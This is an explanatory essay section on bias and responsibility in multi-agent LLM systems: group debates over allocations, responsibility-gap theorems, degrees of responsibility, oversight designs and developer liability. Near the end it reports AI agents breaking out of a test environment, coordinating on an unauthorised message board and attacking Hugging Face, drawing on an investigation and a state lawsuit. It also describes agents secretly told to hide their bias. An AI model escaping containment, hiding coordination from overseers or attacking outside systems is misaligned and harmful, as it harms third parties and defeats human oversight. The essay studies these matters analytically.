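Some of these measures are questionable. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of care, so one hour of nursing counts the same as twelve. Variance is an odd test of libertarianism, which concerns what people are entitled to rather than how equal their outcomes are.

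The next table shows the Rawlsian measure, in percent, for each agent's final proposal. The paper gives no results for libertarian agents.

| Framework of the first agent | First agent, ordinary partner | Ordinary partner | First agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50.4 | 41.8 | 46.2 | 23.3 |
| Egalitarian | 67.3 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 28.3 |
| Rawlsian | 66.8 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 6.1 |
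| Prioritarian | 74.3 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 50.3 |
| Care ethics | 70.3 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 18.5 |

Facing a biased partner made the first agent's proposals somewhat worse on all six measures, under every framework reported, but they remained far better than the biased agent's. Giving an agent a framework also didn't necessarily make it score best on that framework's measure. The prioritarian agent did more for the worst-off patient than the Rawlsian agent, and it scored better than the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian measure.

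Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to a joint allocation fairer than either agent would reach alone. Their scores don't test this, because they cover each agent's separate final proposal and leave out the proposals from before the debate. In the one debate that the paper prints in full, the first agent's proposal became less fair, meeting 50 percent of the worst-off patient's needs at the start but only 25 percent by the end. Both agents also assigned more of one medicine than the hospital had. The statistical tests exclude such impossible allocations, so they can't show how often debates fail in this way.

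### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair debate?

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule for combining rankings must break at least one of his conditions, but such a rule may still work well for the eight patients at hand. Chaki and colleagues go further than the theorem when they argue from it that no debate procedure can guarantee a fair outcome.

The theorem also applies poorly to this experiment. The agents proposed amounts instead of ranking options, and the measures compare patients' utilities, which Arrow's framework leaves out. Even if the agents had debated rankings, the condition violated could be the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a fair procedure may reasonably give up.

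A simpler obstacle is that ethical standards conflict. At the dock, A has the highest utilitarian sum but C is best by maximin, so no debate can satisfy both standards. A person deciding alone would face the same conflict, so combining several agents' views doesn't cause it. A debate can still produce an outcome that is fair by a standard the group has agreed on.

### When a group is more biased than its members

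Testing each agent separately doesn't show how biased the group will be. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built groups of three different models that discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 or was a bad credit risk. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three groups that predicted income, each using two forms of discussion.

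| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap for the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased. Across all 20 groups, discussion usually helped a little, with the median change in the accuracy gap being a drop of 3 percent for income and 8 percent for credit. But in the worst 5 percent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 percent for income and 45 percent for credit.

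Some of this may be noise. With 488 people in the income test, a gap in accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, although testing every system on the same people makes comparisons more precise. The prompts also differed. The groups gave reasons for their answers, while single models were told not to, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of explaining an answer.

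In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course, and secretly instructed some of them to favour one gender in borderline cases. They measured the resulting shift as the fall in the predicted failure rate for the favoured gender plus the rise for the other, compared with the same system without those instructions. If the instructions favoured women, and the predicted failure rate fell from 30 to 20 percent for women and rose from 30 to 35 percent for men, the shift would be 15 percentage points.

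One system had three agents. The first explained patterns in the data, the second made predictions, and the third, a judge, settled disagreements between the predictor and a conventional statistical model. The table shows, in percentage points, the shift towards women in a mathematics course.

| Model | Sum of shifts with one biased agent at a time | Shift with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
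| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise Gemini 3, where the joint effect was nearly double the sum of the separate effects. But the joint effect was smaller than the sum with three of the other four models, and with GPT-5.4 it exceeded the sum by an amount within the margin of error. When only the predictor was biased, the statistical model cut the shift by an average of 74 percent compared with a system without it, but it helped less when the judge was biased too. The secret instructions told agents not to reveal their bias, so a check on the quality of their explanations might have missed it.

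A poor measure can make a group look more biased than it is. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) passed decisions along chains of agents that chose among three people, for example for an organ transplant. They treated equal probabilities for all three as unbiased and measured departures from equality with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient usually rose along the chain, and it doubled in one system running on GPT-4o-mini. But it also rises when an agent becomes surer that the sickest patient should come first. The prompts even told agents to consider age, race and gender.

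A separate count of final choices is better evidence of demographic bias. In that count, a chain running on DeepSeek-V3 favoured younger people, women and Black people. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### How to test a system

To find out whether the delivery agents favour large hauliers over small ones, the dock's owner should run each agent alone, then count a vote among their separate answers, then run the full discussion. If the vote is fair and the discussion isn't, the agents' influence on one another is the likely cause. The agents should have the same information and the same opportunity to reason in all three tests. The owner should also test the group sizes the dock expects to have, since Flint and colleagues found that a group's bias can change as it grows.

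Next, the owner can swap the hauliers' names while keeping the cargo, deadlines and vans the same. Any consistent change in the decisions must come from the names. The owner should also record how the decisions affect people who have no agent, such as the neighbours.

A handful of runs isn't enough to reliably detect a moderate difference in how groups are treated. If large hauliers get the best slot 60 percent of the time and small ones 50 percent, a test needs about 390 independent decisions for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Binkyte ran each combination of conditions only five times. The results should include the worst cases as well as the average, and impossible or unfinished decisions should count as failures.

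The owner should choose the measure before seeing any results. If six independent measures each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one will show a gap that isn't real is 26 percent. Choosing afterwards also makes it easy to defend any decision, since A has the highest total utility and C the lowest Gini coefficient. The owner can prevent this by publishing the measure, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap before the first run.

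## Who is responsible for a group's decision

If tests show that the dock favours large hauliers, or early vans wake the neighbours, somebody has to explain the decision and put it right. People know where to start if one agent decided alone, but if seven agents voted, each can truthfully say that it couldn't have stopped the other six.

### A test for responsibility

Philosophers often start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt stated it in this form in 1969 and gave examples meant to show that it can fail. Computer scientists have turned the principle into a precise test. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

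Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply this test to the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and then two officers have to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch alone. If an officer doesn't turn their key after the president's order, the failure to launch falls into the mechanism's responsibility gap. Nobody is responsible for it, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

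Philosophers also speak of a responsibility gap when whoever caused a harm cannot be morally blamed, as with small children and perhaps AI systems. The test identifies the agents that had the power to prevent an outcome, but it doesn't determine whether a program can deserve blame.

In a simultaneous majority vote among three or more agents, no agent has that power, because the others can outvote it. Plurality voting at the dock has the same problem. Schedule A wins by a single vote, so if one of its supporters had voted for B, B would have won. But that agent could not have guaranteed B's win, because A would still have won if the other six had all voted for A. By this test, nobody is responsible for waking the neighbours. The test is strict because it ignores how the others actually voted, which an agent casting a secret ballot can't know.

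### Why closing every gap takes a decider

Naumov and Tao's other main example is a dean who can approve a proposal, reject it, or pass it to a committee of three that decides by secret majority vote. No committee member is ever responsible for the result, but the dean always is, even after passing the decision on, because the dean could have guaranteed either outcome.

An agent is a dictator at some point in a mechanism if it can force either outcome from there. A mechanism is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, and the agent can differ between courses. Naumov and Tao proved that, for yes-or-no decisions in which agents know all earlier moves, a mechanism has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

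An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could always have forced the opposite result. To see why every other mechanism has a gap, suppose that a mechanism has none and that agent 1 can force a yes from the start.

1. While agent 1 follows its plan for a yes, no other agent can force a no. If one could, the two plans together would have to produce both results.
2. The plan ends in a yes, and somebody must be responsible for it. Only agent 1 can be, so at some point on the way agent 1 could have forced a no.
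3. Agent 1 could therefore have forced a no from the start, by following the plan for a yes until it reached such a point and then switching. This makes it a dictator at the start.

The same reasoning applies if agent 1 can force a no. So at the first step, either there is a dictator or nobody can force anything. If nobody can, the first step makes nobody responsible, and the same argument applies to the next step. If a process ended without a dictator at any step, nobody would be responsible for its result, so every process in a mechanism without gaps must have a dictator at some step.

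The dictator doesn't have to be permanent. The delivery agents could elect a dispatcher every morning to choose the schedule, and the dispatcher would be responsible for that choice. A tie-breaker is not enough, because if two senators vote and the vice president decides only when they disagree, nobody is responsible when they agree.

The theorem needs adjusting when agents lack information. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Picking the other straw would have prevented the result he got, but it seems wrong to blame him for not doing so. Researchers therefore often require that the agent also knew which strategy would prevent the result. Under that requirement, the mechanisms without gaps fall between a stricter and a looser version of elected dictatorship.

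It is hard to determine what an LLM agent knows. In Paliskara and colleagues' dinner-order experiments, the paying assistant had nearly always received the special request, but the request was often missing from the text it was working from. The assistant could have ordered the right food, but whether it knew this depends on whether a message still counts as knowledge when it is no longer in that text.

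### Changing the order of moves

A designer can sometimes close a responsibility gap without appointing a decider, by making the agents act in turn. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a salsa team with one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. The team must present a woman and a man in the same colour or be disqualified, but the three forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours. The table shows who is responsible if each dancer sees the earlier choices.

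| Order of choosing | Responsible for the disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If Ann goes first, either man can save the team by matching her. Two people are then responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. They consider it a flaw because each can leave the problem to the other and blame the other afterwards. If Ann goes last, she can always match one of the men, and neither man can save the team alone, so she is the only one responsible.

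Some responsibility gaps remain whatever order the agents decide in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. So if an innocent prisoner is executed after the board's refusal, neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible.

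This verdict seems too lenient, since the board's refusal alone ensured the execution. Some logicians therefore use a second notion of responsibility, called "seeing to it", which applies to an agent whose action guaranteed the outcome. The board is responsible by that standard, but no individual voter is responsible in a simultaneous majority vote, because no single vote guarantees the outcome.

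The salsa team also shows why Jiang and Naumov find many mechanisms without gaps that are not elected dictatorships. They ask only who is responsible for bad outcomes, whereas Naumov and Tao ask about good outcomes too. Suppose Ann chooses red and Bob matches her, so the team qualifies. Ann and Bob couldn't have guaranteed a disqualification, because Charles might have matched Ann, and by the time Charles chose, the team had already qualified. Naumov and Tao would count this as a gap. Jiang and Naumov would not, because they don't require anyone to be responsible for a good outcome.

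Giving every agent a veto ensures that someone is responsible for a bad decision, but it may leave no one responsible when the group fails to decide, which can also be harmful. If every delivery agent could veto schedule A, all seven would be responsible whenever A went ahead. Requiring everyone's vote usually left Cho and colleagues' groups without a decision, however, and no agent could have guaranteed one.

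### How hard gaps are to find

The salsa team is small enough to check by hand, but 30 agents with two options each can act in more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov studied mechanisms that a designer describes with a compact logical formula instead of a full list of combinations. To rule out a gap, one must show that for every combination of actions that ends badly, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever the others did later. This check has three layers (every, some, every), and each layer multiplies the possibilities.

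They proved that checking for gaps is as hard as any problem with three such layers, and that checking for diffusion is as hard as any problem with two. An efficient general method for either would imply that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking that a mechanism has neither flaw is no harder than checking for diffusion alone, even though it seems to include checking for gaps.

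These results concern the worst case as groups grow. If the seven delivery agents each named one of three schedules in turn, there would be only 2,187 possible sequences of votes, and ordinary code could check them all.

### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that distinguishes a close vote from a landslide. Asking whether an agent could have guaranteed a different result does not make this distinction. Under their measure, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the agent's own vote became decisive.

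If a group of eleven votes 11 to 0, each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that member's vote could decide the result. If the vote is 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a degree of 1. The three delivery agents that voted for A in the plurality vote also have a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching to B.

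This measure assigns responsibility in a simultaneous vote, where nobody is responsible under the stricter test. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the 11 to 0 vote and to 6 in the 6 to 5 vote, so they are not shares of the blame. Each agent's degree also falls as the majority grows. In a unanimous vote of 1,001 agents, it is only 1/501, so an owner using duplicated voters could make every copy look nearly blameless. The owner should therefore answer for all its copies together.

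*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) measures responsibility in units of probability, based on how far a choice raises the chance of a bad outcome. Heitzig and Hiller want to stop agents from dodging blame by pointing to uncertainty. For example, someone who shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded should bear full responsibility, even if the gun turns out to be empty. They also leave out an agent's predictions about what others will do, so an agent couldn't excuse a harmful vote by saying it expected to be outvoted.

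Heitzig and Hiller's approach covers groups and individuals, and both responsibility for past choices and the duty to act before harm occurs. It deliberately errs towards assigning too much responsibility. After applying several measures to voting and other cases, they found that most of the properties one might want held in some version, but no measure was clearly the best. A group that uses such a measure to divide compensation should therefore choose the formula before anything goes wrong, or each member will argue for the one that favours it.

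### Blaming the group, or whoever left the gap

Even when no single agent could have prevented a harm, several agents acting together might have. Under the usual definition of group responsibility, a group is responsible if it could have prevented the harm but could not have done so if any member had dropped out.

At the dock, any four agents could have kept A from winning by all voting for B, so 35 different groups qualify. Strangely, one of them consists of the four agents that rank A last. They split their votes between B and C when they could have coordinated, so as a group they are responsible for A's victory, but few people would want them to compensate the neighbours. Group responsibility fills the gap left by individual responsibility, but someone still has to divide it among the members.

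*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) looks instead for an individual who could have prevented the gap. If nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference, the reviewer assigned to it is responsible. If no reviewer was assigned, the chair who should have assigned one has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible.

In another example, three factories, A, B and C, decide in that order whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant each into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary sense because it could have saved the fish. If A holds back but B dumps, B has second-order responsibility, because C would have been responsible for any deaths if B had held back. If A dumps, it has third-order responsibility, because holding back would have ensured that B or C had ordinary or second-order responsibility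 for any deaths.

Jiang and Naumov proved that when n agents each act once in a fixed order, at least one agent is always responsible to some order no higher than n. Higher-order responsibility avoids dividing the blame within a group, but its labels can seem far too mild. Factory A kills the fish by itself yet gets only third-order responsibility, while C gets ordinary responsibility for the same act. Checking for a responsibility gap also gets harder with each additional order. The proof requires agents to act in turn, so it doesn't cover a secret simultaneous vote.

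### Shared power or a clear bearer

A group can't share power equally in a single vote and also have one member answerable for every outcome. It can come closer to both by giving someone power over harms only. Suppose the delivery agents keep their vote, but a dispatcher can veto schedule A because it wakes the neighbours. The dispatcher is responsible if it lets A go ahead. If it vetoes A, the agents still choose between B and C. This works only if at least one schedule is harmless. Otherwise, the dispatcher could prevent one harm only by allowing another.

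Several agents can hold such a power at once. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) propose k-oversight in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, which means that every harmful outcome has at least k agents responsible for it. In their example, six factories act in turn, and each dumps waste into one of the two lakes it borders. Each of the three lakes has four factories on its shore, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent directs all the factories, it alone is responsible for any fish deaths.

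Now suppose one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. Either agent can send one load to each lake. If one does, no lake can receive more than three loads, because the other agent has only two factories on any lake. Either agent can therefore protect all the fish, even if the other malfunctions or wants to kill them, and both are responsible if any die.

Mohsen and Naumov proved that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents can achieve it. Adding agents doesn't necessarily add safeguards. The seven voters at the dock provide none, because no single agent can stop a harmful majority. If the designer lists every decision point, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable division or show that none exists.

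Mohsen and Naumov use "oversight" for what Jiang and Naumov call "diffusion". Which term fits depends on how the agents behave, because a backup helps only if it acts. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget experiments, larger teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents were much less likely to act at all, as one would expect if each agent left the work to the others. A dock with two safety checkers could reduce this risk by requiring both to approve each schedule. A schedule would then be blocked if either checker failed to respond, though this might also leave the vans unloaded.

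### A final decider with records

Some designers of LLM agent systems let a single agent decide. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several models answer the same task separately. A reasoning agent with sole authority to decide then compares their answers, removes unsupported or unsafe claims and writes the final version. The system also keeps every model's original answer so that an auditor can see where the models disagreed.

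In one application, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each wrote a podcast script from the same news articles, and the reasoning agent combined them. Bandara and colleagues report fewer invented statements than with single models. They also used the design for higher-stakes tasks, such as psychiatric diagnosis. They evaluated it more for transparency and consistency than for accuracy alone.

If the reasoning agent is free to reach either answer, it is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense and there is no responsibility gap. Knowing which agent decided doesn't ensure that it decided well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, some models acting as sole decision-maker copied the ballots they saw even when the ballots were random. Bandara and colleagues' reasoning agent also discards outliers, so it could throw out the one correct diagnosis, though the saved answers would let a doctor find it later.

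To establish who could have prevented a harm, an auditor would need records of the agents' answers, which actions were open to each agent at each step, what information it had, and who set the rules. Without these details, the auditor couldn't tell an agent that ignored a warning from one that never received it.

Punishing an agent may not work even when it has been identified as responsible. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was penalized in the previous round. The system therefore has to enforce the penalty, for example by withdrawing the agent's access. Johnson proposes a series of increasingly severe sanctions but didn't test them in the paper's simulations.

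Another option is to block harmful decisions before anyone can carry them out. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues that even if each agent is safe on its own, it is unclear who is responsible for a harm that none of them chose. For example, agents acting for tenants and owners might agree on a heating plan that leaves some flats too cold. Ghoroghi proposes an independent checker that simulates the building and refuses commands that would break its basic rules. People affected by its decisions would be entitled to reasons, an appeal and a remedy.

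Such a checker would be responsible for any harm it could have blocked, which moves the problem to whoever runs it. Its simulation may also be wrong, for instance because of a faulty sensor. Ghoroghi leaves for further research who audits the checker and what happens when it wrongly blocks or allows something.

### Liability of developers and deployers

A program has no money to pay compensation. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. A court can then ask what a company should have done, without first working out which of its agents could have prevented the harm.

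California is taking this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to hundreds of agents but places responsibility on the company.

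According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

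*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. California's claims are still allegations, and the case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

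Foreseeability matters here because the counterfactual test alone is too broad. A company can prevent every harm its agents might do by never running them, so the test would make it responsible even for freak accidents. Asking whether the company should have foreseen the harm separates carelessness from bad luck. It also gives companies a reason to study how their agents behave in groups, although a company might prefer not to look if its findings could later count against it.

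Other legal claims demand less proof of fault. Florida's separate suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns people's conversations with ChatGPT, not groups of agents. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, its claims include negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. Strict liability would help victims of a group decision when nobody can find the faulty step, but it also makes careful companies pay and might discourage some useful systems.

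OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the California case may offer little guidance on how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer. At the dock, one company might have built the model, seven hauliers might have given the agents their instructions, and the dock's owner chose the voting rule. The owner could have removed schedule A from the ballot, so it is counterfactually responsible for waking the neighbours, but no single haulier is, although three of them got the schedule they wanted. Before the first vote, the owner could require every haulier that uses the dock to pay into a compensation fund, so that the neighbours don't have to prove whose vote woke them.
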